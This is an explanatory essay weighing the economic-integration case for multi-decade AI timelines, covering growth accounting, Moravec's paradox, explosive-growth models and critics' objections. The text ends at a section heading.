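# The economic-integration case for multi-decade timelines to transformative AI

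## What the authors forecast, and the argument in outline

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett made the economic-integration case for multi-decade timelines to transformative AI in essays and interviews between December 2024 and May 2025. "Timelines" are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by multiplying the rate of economic growth. The three expect AI to have its largest effects by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and they doubt that AI research can advance quickly while the rest of the economy stays much as it is. In April 2025, Erdil's central estimate for AI that can do every job that needs only a computer was around 2045, about 20 years away.

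### The authors and their texts

All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that studies what drives progress in AI and how it will affect the economy. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022, according to Fortune. Erdil, a senior researcher there, led its weekly newsletter and was its main writer. *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) describes the newsletter as less formal than a full-length paper. Most of the material here is similarly informal. The case rests on short essays and long conversations, with rough calculations instead of a full model.

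The argument began with a newsletter essay of 27 December 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, in which Erdil (2024) asked which tasks AI will take over soonest. Moravec's paradox is that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

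Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in March 2025, sets out the economic argument. In a podcast the same month, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts, Erdil as the most cautious forecaster at Epoch and Barnett as perhaps the boldest. In April the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu at length. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025), published on 26 April, is the text that gives the argument a forecast date. On 30 May, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) applied the same reasoning to software engineering in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They concluded that AI may begin automating the profession before almost any other office job but finish after most of them.

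By then the authors had a company together, Mechanize, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched on 17 April 2025 in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*. Its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy", and they put its market at the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world's workers earn. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces and sells them to the leading AI labs. Models are graded there on tasks such as fixing a bug in a program, and the labs use the grades to train them.

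The company gives the authors a commercial interest in part of their thesis. It sells practice at ordinary work, so it does better if the labs believe that ordinary work is where they can make the most money, and the announcement presents that belief as the company's bet. Patel disclosed an investment in the firm. The late date looks less like a sales pitch, because Erdil had put a similar milestone 40 years off in November 2023, well before the company existed, and a start-up gains little by telling investors that its goal is two decades away. Besiroglu and Erdil now work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In August 2026, Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, reported talks in which Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Google had completed the deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购* (2026), a Chinese-language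 report that relays Business Insider.

### Tasks, jobs and remote work

Erdil forecasts when AI will fully automate remote work, meaning that it can do literally everything people do in jobs that need only a computer. Patel had asked when to expect a drop-in remote worker, an AI that can take over a remote job as a new hire would. Besiroglu answered that it depends on whether such a worker must do everything or only most things, and Erdil chose everything. In the March podcast, Erdil had gone further and counted any job that people could in principle do remotely, whether or not they do so now. An AI that handled nineteen remote tasks out of twenty would change office life enormously but would not reach this milestone. Many forecasts with earlier dates are for less demanding milestones.

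Erdil uses travel agents to illustrate the difference between automating a task and automating a job. In April 2025, AI systems could not reliably book a flight, and Patel asked how much it would matter if they could by the end of 2026. Erdil replied that it would not matter much. He thought they would probably manage it by the end of 2025, but said people wrongly imagine that booking flights and hotels is most of what a travel agent does. As an illustration, if booking took up a tenth of an agent's five-day week, software that did it perfectly would free half a day. The agency would still need someone for the other four and a half days, for example to work out what a vague customer wants or to rearrange a trip after a cancelled connection.

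Patel objected that the rest of computer work is made up of tasks like booking a flight. Erdil replied that everything people do is likewise made up of body movements, and that the difficulty lies in combining the pieces. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle how hard it will be for a machine to combine them.

The milestone is also somewhat loosely defined. The podcast forecasts when an AI system will first be *able* to do any remote job, but the April essay dates the same event by AI's revenue, which can lag behind ability by however long employers take to buy and install the system.

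### The argument in five premises

The authors never numbered their premises, but the argument divides naturally into five.

1. *Broad automation is what transforms the economy.* Broad automation is the use of AI to do ordinary labour throughout the economy, as opposed to research alone. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research and development, by Epoch AI's reckoning, so most of the value of automation lies outside the laboratory. New ideas do raise living standards in the long run. They need factories, supply chains and customers to do it, and those have to grow as well.

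2. *A research job needs almost all the skills of other jobs.* In 2025 models did best at the parts of research that look like an examination, such as proofs and short programs. A working researcher also needs agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in an open environment without guidance. Long-context competence matters too: the ability to stay coherent, and to use what one has learned, over a long task or a large body of material. So do many people in quite ordinary office jobs need both. If that is right, AI that can replace a researcher outright can already replace most other workers, and there will be no early period in which machines do all the science while people do everything else. The Moravec essay might seem to point the other way, since it lists the abstract reasoning parts of AI research among the tasks that AI will take over early. The two are consistent only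 if those parts fall well short of the whole job.

3. *AI research depends on experiment compute.* "Compute" is computing power, and experiment compute is the share of it that AI researchers use to test ideas. The rival view relies on a software-only singularity, a runaway loop in which AI improves its own software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Two numbers largely decide whether such a loop can run. The returns to research, written *r*, say how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles; if research effort is the only input, the loop speeds up when *r* is above 1. The elasticity of substitution says how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the scarcer input holds output back. In that case a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon be short of experiments to learn from. Erdil concedes that the arguments here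 "are not very strong" and leaves the loop roughly a one-in-ten chance over the following decade.

4. *AI agents will be costly to run.* An agent is an AI system that acts through many steps on a user's behalf, and it may generate a great deal of text for each action. This uses up inference compute, the computing power that goes into running a trained model. Erdil expects AI to need, at first, at least as much of it as the brains of the people it replaces. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, with FLOP/s for operations per second. Erdil puts a human brain at around 10^15 FLOP/s, about the same as one Nvidia H100, the chip whose capacity serves as a common measure, the "H100 equivalent". In April 2025 the world had only a few million H100 equivalents. On that footing all of them together matched the brains of a few million people, some three orders of magnitude (factors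 of ten) short of the world's population.

5. *Current economic trends are therefore the best guide, and they will probably slow.* If nothing is about to set off a sudden acceleration, a forecaster can judge the pace of automation from what customers pay for AI. Erdil calculates that AI revenue would reach the level of the world's remote wages in about eight years if it kept growing at its recent rate. Young industries seldom keep that up, and allowing for a slowdown stretches the eight years to about twenty.

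The resulting median arrival date is about 2045, though this is Erdil's figure more than the group's. Besiroglu shortened the timeline by five years, or about a fifth, and Barnett expected the necessary capabilities sooner still. Erdil's forecast was also wide, with about a 30 percent chance of full automation within ten years. By November 2026, his median for "full automation" had moved up to 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

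Much of the argument rebuts reasons to expect a sudden break. Extrapolating the revenue trend gives a date in the early 2030s, and Erdil arrives at the 2040s because he expects growth to slow. He doesn't put the date much earlier than the 2030s because he doubts there will be a software-only singularity. A reader who thinks such a singularity is likely has little reason to consult revenue figures, since they describe a period that is about to end. Someone who shares Erdil's doubt but expects revenue to keep compounding could disagree with him by ten years or more for that reason alone.

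### Between AI 2027 and the economists

Erdil wrote the April essay to argue against timelines of one to ten years, which had become a default in the field. The best-known statement of that view was AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published shortly before. Its authors expect AI to automate research first. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in the November 2026 conversation with Patel that companies will fully automate AI research, that progress will then speed up, probably by a lot, and that the present weaknesses of AI systems, such as their need for so much data, will disappear fairly quickly. They therefore watch a different milestone from Erdil's, the "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than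 on the world's best human team without AI. They now expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, held a similar view on timing. Erdil reported that Amodei thought AI might be two or three years away from surpassing "almost all humans at almost everything". MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) gives the date as shortly after 2027. Amodei also differs from the three authors on where the benefits will come from. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five kinds of benefit, and Epoch AI counts three of them as research, in biology, neuroscience and economics.

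On the other side are economists such as William Nordhaus, who, by Erdil's account, still thinks that more than a century may remain. One way to reach such a figure is to project forward the growth in the share of the economy that AI has already automated, which was tiny in 2025. Erdil told Patel that the economist Robin Hanson likes to reason this way, and that it gives an answer in centuries. The authors reject this method because they expect automation, once it is broad, to speed up further automation. AI labour would raise output, and businesses would reinvest part of that output in chips, power stations and more AI labour. Erdil remarks that a 20-year median is quite aggressive compared with what most people in the world expect.

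### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

Because of that feedback, the authors expect AI to lead eventually to explosive growth, meaning that the whole economy grows about ten times faster than today, at roughly 30 percent a year or more. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. Barnett added that even AI as good as people at everything might not push growth past 30 percent. Epoch AI expects several highly disruptive waves of automation before any such acceleration, with job losses large enough for everyone to notice.

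They disagree with much of the field over the phrase "intelligence explosion", the usual name for a rapid rise in AI ability that AI research itself drives. Besiroglu told Patel that the phrase is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed in the same period, and people moved from the countryside into cities. Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered as much as the added power. Smarter machines would likewise be one of many changes.

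The comparison is more useful for explaining the authors' view than for defending it. AI systems already help build their successors, which steam engines never did. How much this difference matters depends on how far AI research can progress without more chips and more data from the outside world.

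## Why the authors expect growth to come from ordinary work, not research

Erdil and Barnett used American productivity statistics to defend the authors' first premise, which is about what makes economies grow. In their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they accepted that AI able to do all research and development (R&D), and used only for that, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they denied that research would be its most valuable use.

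### Where American growth came from

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.9 percent a year. Economists use growth accounting to divide this growth among its causes. Part of it came from capital deepening, which means that each worker had more machines, buildings and software. Most of the rest was growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the amount of output produced from the same labour and capital. TFP grew about 0.8 percent a year, and any direct contribution from research is part of that 0.8 percent.

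The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits research financed by private firms with about 0.2 points. Public research is only a quarter of all R&D spending, but it seems to benefit the rest of the economy more than private research does. Erdil and Barnett used an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens to put its contribution at roughly another 0.2 points.

| Source of growth in US output per hour, 1988–2022 | Points a year (approximate) | Share of the total |
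|---|---|---|
| More capital per worker | 0.95 | half |
| Private R&D | 0.2 | a tenth |
| Public R&D | 0.2 | a tenth |
| Everything else, such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of known techniques | 0.55 | three-tenths |

The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, and this five-to-one ratio matches the ratio of their contributions to growth. The match is informative only if returns to both kinds of investment diminish equally fast, which the authors assume.

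Erdil and Barnett then compared the elasticities of output to labour and to R&D, meaning the percentage by which output rises when each input grows by 1 percent. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, and they put the one for R&D at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. So 10 percent more labour raises output by about 6 percent, and 10 percent more R&D raises it by a little over 1 percent. From these figures and the 20-to-1 ratio of spending on all labour to spending on research labour, they concluded that automating the work employers already spend the most on would create the most value.

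The 20-to-1 ratio supports their case less than it appears to. Elasticities compare equal percentage increases, but the same number of AI workers would expand the small research workforce by a much larger percentage than the workforce in ordinary jobs. Suppose a country acquires AI workers equal to 1 percent of its labour force. In ordinary jobs, they would raise output by about 0.6 percent. If they all went into research, they would expand the research workforce by about 20 percent and, at an elasticity of 0.12, eventually raise output by about 2 percent. The real gain would be smaller and slower, because the 0.12 covers laboratories and equipment as well as people. Still, the first AI workers might well add more to growth in research than in ordinary jobs.

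That advantage shrinks as research expands. If both elasticities stayed constant, output would be highest with about one worker in six doing research, compared with roughly one in twenty today. Most AI workers would still be doing ordinary jobs. In practice companies would probably stop well short of one in six, because most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it.

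### Objections to the accounting

Those outside benefits are hard to measure, and critics think the official figures miss many of them. Erdil and Barnett find this plausible but doubt that it changes the ranking. TFP differs between countries and decades for many reasons besides research. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assumed in an influential 2020 paper, the elasticity for R&D would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

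Capital deepening is a harder problem for them. The accounts record that a firm bought a machine, but not whether someone had to invent it first. In standard growth theory, adding more machines of the same kind brings diminishing gains, so long-run investment depends on new ideas to keep it worthwhile. The Stanford economist Charles Jones started from this point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk to business-school alumni.

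A common way to credit ideas with the investment they induce is to divide TFP growth by labour's share of output, about 0.6. This raises TFP's contribution from 0.8 points to 1.3, or 70 percent of all growth in output per hour. If research accounts for half of TFP growth, its share of growth in output per hour rises from 20 percent to 35. The authors' figure is therefore near the bottom of a wide range.

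Past shares may also be a poor guide to a world with abundant AI researchers. Human scientists take decades to train, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and can think hard for only a few hours a day. Critics of the essay argued that these limits have always held research back and that AI would remove them.

How much this would help depends on what else research needs. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks in which slow tasks limit the gains from speeding up others. In this model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress only in proportion to their share of the research budget. If machines account for a fifth of a laboratory's spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up its progress by about 2 percent. The effect grows as machines take on more of the tasks.

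Adding researchers has limits too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. The assumption holds only while people can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. The author nevertheless expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

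Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present the strongest quantitative challenge to the premise in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They modelled two feedback loops: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years, so on those assumptions very little broad automation has to come first. Bottlenecks did not overturn the result as long as task automation advanced fast enough, but whether it will is a large part of the disagreement between Erdil and his critics.

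Forethought's related piece *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. Chip production has the highest odds and also needs the most factories and construction, which fits the authors' view of what growth requires.

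Other critics accepted the accounting but objected to economic value as the measure, arguing that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it added to GDP. Barnett replied that his claim was about output: automating R&D alone would raise it by significantly less than automating labour broadly, excluding R&D. He had not claimed that technological progress was unimportant, but he argued that it needs infrastructure, tools and supporting labour, first to run the experiments and then to spread the results. When a reader suspected that he did not believe in superhuman AI, he answered that he expects AI to match or exceed people in virtually every domain in the long run.

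The reply clarifies and narrows the thesis. Another objection was that a government might first automate research into weapons, hacking and chip design, and gain a decisive advantage over its rivals while GDP barely moved. Output elasticities can't show whether that would happen.

### How reinvested output could make growth explosive

The authors' growth forecasts rely on a mechanism from a paper that predates the essay, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A rich country can build factories quickly, but it can't quickly add adult workers. AI workers would remove that limit because the country could buy more of them with its own output.

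The simplest version of their model has no technological progress. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10^22 operations a year. Hardware at the time delivered about 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar, so an AI worker would cost about $15,000. In the model, the economy grows faster than 30 percent a year if that cost is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. A cost of $15,000 meets this condition once *s* reaches about 0.2, a rate that Western countries have achieved in the past. The calculation assumes that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI workers are as productive as the average American.

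In a second version, part of the investment pays for research. Output is *AK^β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is all capital, including machines that do people's work. New ideas get harder to find as *A* rises, but growth still keeps accelerating whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1, where λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves for each 1 percent increase in research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu took 0.32 as the best available estimate of λ/φ for the US economy. With that value, growth keeps accelerating if β exceeds 0.68, so it can do so even if doubling all capital less than doubles output.

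In these models, automating ordinary work is enough to make growth fast, and research keeps it accelerating. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, likewise found dramatic effects from fully automating production alone, because machines could then make more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu still put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. They were unsure about regulation, shortages of land and energy, and the pace of automation.

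### What GATE adds

Both versions begin with AI that can already replace human labour. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of the earlier period, when AI can do only some jobs. Investment buys computing power and better hardware and software. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, AI and people produce output together, and part of it goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investment that makes people best off over time.

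Growth accelerated earlier in the simulations than Epoch AI's researchers expected. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth could exceed 20 percent a year with only 30 percent of tasks automated, and 30 percent a year with 50 to 70 percent automated. They added three obstacles: AI companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers who never find other work. With all three, growth still reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

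Some of the model's results are unrealistic. Its standard settings gave growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and an ideal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Accounting for uncertainty and uncaptured benefits reduced the ideal investment only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less.

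Two simplifications limit what GATE can show about the authors' premise. It treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people at every task, which leaves out the need to build robots for physical work such as mending a roof or caring for a patient. It also excludes technological progress outside AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists this exclusion among the model's main limitations and notes that it may make the growth estimates too low. GATE therefore supports the claim that broad automation can produce very fast growth, but it can't show that broad automation matters more than research, because it doesn't include most research.

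### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used similar economics and got far slower growth. In their model, production is a chain of necessary tasks, and output depends heavily on the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links". Their elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. GATE's standard setting works out at about 0.6, which makes it much easier to compensate for a scarce task with more of the others.

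If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. All mental work accounts for perhaps a third of GDP, and an unlimited amount of it would raise output by a little under a fifth. With σ at 0.6, the gain from unlimited mental work would be about 85 percent, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. The formula omits the further gains from displaced office workers moving into the remaining jobs.

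The second case is close to Erdil's milestone, the full automation of remote work. If Jones and Tonetti are right about σ, reaching that milestone would bring a large one-off gain but not explosive growth, which would require machines that could also do most physical work.

Jones and Tonetti tested their account on American history. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about four-fifths in 2023. If machines had stayed confined to the tasks they did in 1950, the sector would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth. This supports Erdil and Barnett because it traces growth to the spread of machines across more kinds of work. The evidence is soft, however, because Jones and Tonetti got the task shares by asking ChatGPT.

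They projected growth in two main cases. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been without acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. By May 2026 Jones had raised the 2040 figure in the fast case to 13 percent.

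A result in the January draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper is awkward for Erdil and Barnett. Jones and Tonetti found that automation would leave output per person in 2040 only 4 percent above its previous trend, but 22 percent above it with a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity. In that draft, a moderate improvement in research did more for growth over two decades than the whole expected acceleration from automation. Jones and Tonetti have since revised the model.

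Critics think the model leaves out what is new about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no growing stock of digital workers and no way for AI to improve itself. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the scarce tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots as capable as a typical worker around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, limited by things like energy. The argument is sound if the robots arrive, but most of the disagreement is about when they will.

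Erdil and Barnett's case against a software-only singularity relies on weak links, so they can't simply dismiss the idea here. They cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing as a sign of how strong such bottlenecks can be. If tasks across the economy are even harder to substitute for one another, broad automation will also stay slow until it is nearly complete.

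### Which jobs would go first

Erdil and Barnett predict that ordinary jobs will be automated before research, and they base this on a list of researchers' tasks. The US occupational survey O*NET lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for 6 of them, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses, was among those 6. They judged that handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies all require more than abstract reasoning.

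They then had GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that also need complicated computer use, and those that need someone physically present. Much of the work fell outside the first group.

This is weak evidence. Both sets of labels are guesses, the first by the authors and the second by a language model working from one-line job descriptions. Some are debatable. For example, teaching laboratory procedures to students counted as abstract reasoning, while planning a study did not. A count of tasks is also a poor measure of how researchers divide their time. Most importantly, the dispute about an intelligence explosion is mainly about the job of AI researchers, who work almost entirely at a computer, whereas medical scientists work with tissue and chemicals.

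Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a small and earlier study, is more directly relevant. Participants named reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty as the obstacles to automating their work. They all expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed widely about how much that would matter. Some said AI might take on at least half of their working day, while one considered a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent extremely optimistic.

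By late 2026 they had turned out to be right about coding. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and has proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Finding security flaws in software, another job for highly trained specialists, has also changed quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June. That is more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws by itself. The count measures disclosures, not jobs, but AI was evidently doing difficult technical work on a large scale before it could replace an estate agent or a shop assistant, two of the ordinary jobs Erdil and Barnett had mentioned.

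A casual reader of their essay would have expected a different order, but this doesn't refute their prediction, which was about whole jobs. AI had not fully replaced either researchers or most office workers. Programming is both ordinary paid work and a part of AI research, so both sides can count it in their favor. Radiology shows how long a job can outlast the automation of its best-known task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because, as Jones explains, they do much more than read scans.

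The prediction is weakest where it moves from what AI can do to how employers will have used it. Even if the AI that could replace a researcher could also replace an accountant, thousands of accountancy firms would still have to buy it, check it and reorganise around it, while an AI company could use it for research the same week. Critics of the essay give further reasons to expect research to be automated early. AI researchers are so well paid that even very expensive AI could be worth using in their place. Few regulations stand in the way, the companies have detailed records of their own work to train on, and research, unlike surgery, can tolerate many bad ideas for the sake of one good one.

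If a company left its research to AI while most office workers still had their jobs, that would show the authors were wrong about which work AI automates first.

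## Moravec's paradox as a guide to what is automated next

In the economic-integration case, the predictions about which work AI will automate first go back to an observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he noted that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but nobody could build one that saw and moved as well as a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had up to a billion years to refine the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On his account, abstract thought seems hard because people are still bad at it, and it need not be hard for a machine.

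Erdil thought this explanation captured something important but left too much out. Communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. In his December 2024 essay, he therefore starts with the more basic question of how much of the brain evolution could have designed.

### What the genome can hold

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, joined by about 100 trillion connections, or synapses. If each synapse is like one adjustable number in an artificial neural network and takes up one byte, the brain stores about 100 terabytes. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil counts as about 400 megabytes, though at two bits per base pair it would be about 750. On either figure, the brain holds over 100,000 times as much information as the genome, and plants share a significant part of that genome without having brains.

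Genes therefore can't set the strength of each connection. They have room for the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and the rules by which it learns, and the rest must come from experience. In machine learning terms, evolution designed the network and the training method, and each lifetime is a separate training run. The argument is convincing for the brain as a whole but less so for particular skills, because a small set of genetic instructions can produce an elaborate structure. A foal, for example, walks within hours of birth, so its genes must supply much more than the ability to learn.

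The same picture gives an estimate of how much computation a human education takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and counting each firing as one operation gives 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the total by age 30 is 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The largest AI training runs passed 10^24 FLOP around the beginning of 2023, and the resulting models had seen far more data than any person does. They would have been superhuman if their algorithms had been as good as the brain's. Because they were not superhuman, Erdil concluded that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks.

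In March 2025, Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* used these figures to estimate the odds of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil assumed that finding algorithms as good as the brain's would take at least as much computation as the field had already used, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP, and at most 10^45 FLOP, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He treated every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. If the field's cumulative total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 16 to 20 percent. He halved the 20 percent figure to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true chance should be significantly higher than 10 percent because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting, for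 which he offers little reason beyond caution.

### Which tasks come early

Evolution should have highly refined the algorithm behind a skill if the skill is old and being better at it helped animals survive and breed. Age matters because selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common among bacteria. Usefulness explains why communication is an exception to Moravec's account, which troubled Erdil, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but general reasoning is too recent to meet the first.

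Erdil also proposes using the variation between people in a skill as a rough measure of how far evolution has refined it. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons. Where selection has been strong, people have similar ability, so they take the skill for granted and call it easy. This is why chess looks harder than talking, and talking harder than controlling one's muscles. Among skills that take equally long to learn, he expects AI to master first those in which the best people are furthest ahead of the average person.

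His list of work to be automated early begins with the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. It also includes software engineering, which has plenty of training data, as well as novels, music and digital art. Large parts of senior management are on the list because running a big organisation is a new skill that people vary widely in. He expects AI to make managers much more productive without replacing them, since data is scarce and there are legal and social reasons to keep a person in charge. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come late because their jobs demand more of the eyes and hands than those of teachers and pharmacists, who also work in person.

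Economists usually arrive at a different order by asking which tasks resemble those that computers already do. Frey and Osborne's 2013 study assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency, but within a few years neural networks were learning tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Eloundou and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a need for scientific skill protects a task from language models. Erdil concluded the opposite, because evolution has hardly refined scientific reasoning. He also warned against extrapolating from AI's present abilities to tasks it cannot yet do, though seven weeks later he based his own date for full automation on a trend in revenue.

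### Whether agency is old or new

The early list fits the 2025 argument only if AI research involves much more than its abstract parts. Moravec's paradox can explain why the rest is hard to automate only if the rest depends on skills that evolution has refined. In a job done at a screen, those skills would have to be mostly agency and long-context competence. The December essay includes neither, and says that its two conditions pick out exactly the skills of perception and movement. The prediction about programmers also changed. The essay listed software engineering *roles* among those to be automated early, whereas by May 2025 the prediction was that AI would start on that profession early and finish late.

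In the April interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that abilities tend to go together in people, so someone who wins programming contests is probably a good engineer, but that this link is weaker in AI systems. OpenAI's o3-mini seemed to be the best model at contest problems in early 2025, but it wasn't the most helpful for everyday programming. Erdil made the same point about tests of AI research, which consist of short, self-contained problems with a clear score. A person who did well on them would probably make a good researcher, because they would also have many ordinary abilities that nobody thinks to test.

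Patel immediately objected that people, unlike other animals, can make long-term plans and carry them out, as when they book a flight. If planning evolved so recently, then by the logic of the paradox AI should acquire it quickly.

Erdil answered that animals already have most of what a good worker needs, including skilled movement and the pursuit of long-term goals. He thought that adding an animal's abilities to those of current models might be enough for general intelligence. In his view, humans surpassed other animals because language and imitation let them learn from one another, which is a far more efficient source of training data than raw experience. Patel objected that a lion's goal of hunting gazelles came from evolution, and that a lion in the Sahara would not switch to lizards. Erdil replied that the genome has little room for such instructions, and that a human with no relevant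 training would do only slightly better than the lion.

The reply is clever and fits the genome argument, but it stretches the word "agency" a long way. Stalking a gazelle takes patience and constant adjustment to what the prey does. Running a six-month project also takes a written plan, a guess at what colleagues will think, and the judgement to drop a goal that no longer makes sense, all of which seem closer to language than to hunting. If AI lacks the skills used in stalking, the authors have a reason to expect slow progress in office work. If it lacks the additional skills used in running a project, Patel is right, and the paradox doesn't support the authors' case on office work, where they need it most.

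### An untested pattern

A more basic objection from critics is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and check whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that defeat both, such as picking hit songs or reading a lost script. The pattern might disappear if those tasks were included.

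Erdil can accept much of this. He rejects the view that what is difficult for people is unrelated to what is difficult for machines, and he thinks brains and artificial networks work on similar principles. The complaint is stronger against his use of variation between people. Adults hardly differ at noughts and crosses either, yet a beginner can program a computer to play it perfectly. Small differences may show that evolution has refined a skill, or only that the task is simple. He does call the measure one signal among many.

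The evolutionary story is also open to doubt. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, could work out how to stack blocks but failed once a problem had no fixed rules. Reasoning about a court case or a patient takes common sense, which may rest on the same ancient abilities that are hard to copy according to the paradox. Critics suggest that how easily a task can be automated depends instead on how easily a machine can check its answers. A chess program can learn from the results of millions of games against itself, but no one can grade legal arguments in such numbers.

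Both explanations predict early success in mathematics and programming. Their predictions differ for novels and corporate strategy, which Erdil lists among the tasks to be automated early, although neither has an automatic grader. They may also differ for AI research. Many of its results can be scored, for example by how well a newly trained model predicts text, so ease of checking is a reason to expect much more than its abstract parts to be automated early. However, the experiments that produce those scores are expensive, and a method that scores well in a small test doesn't always work as well in a large model.

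### Mathematics after April 2025

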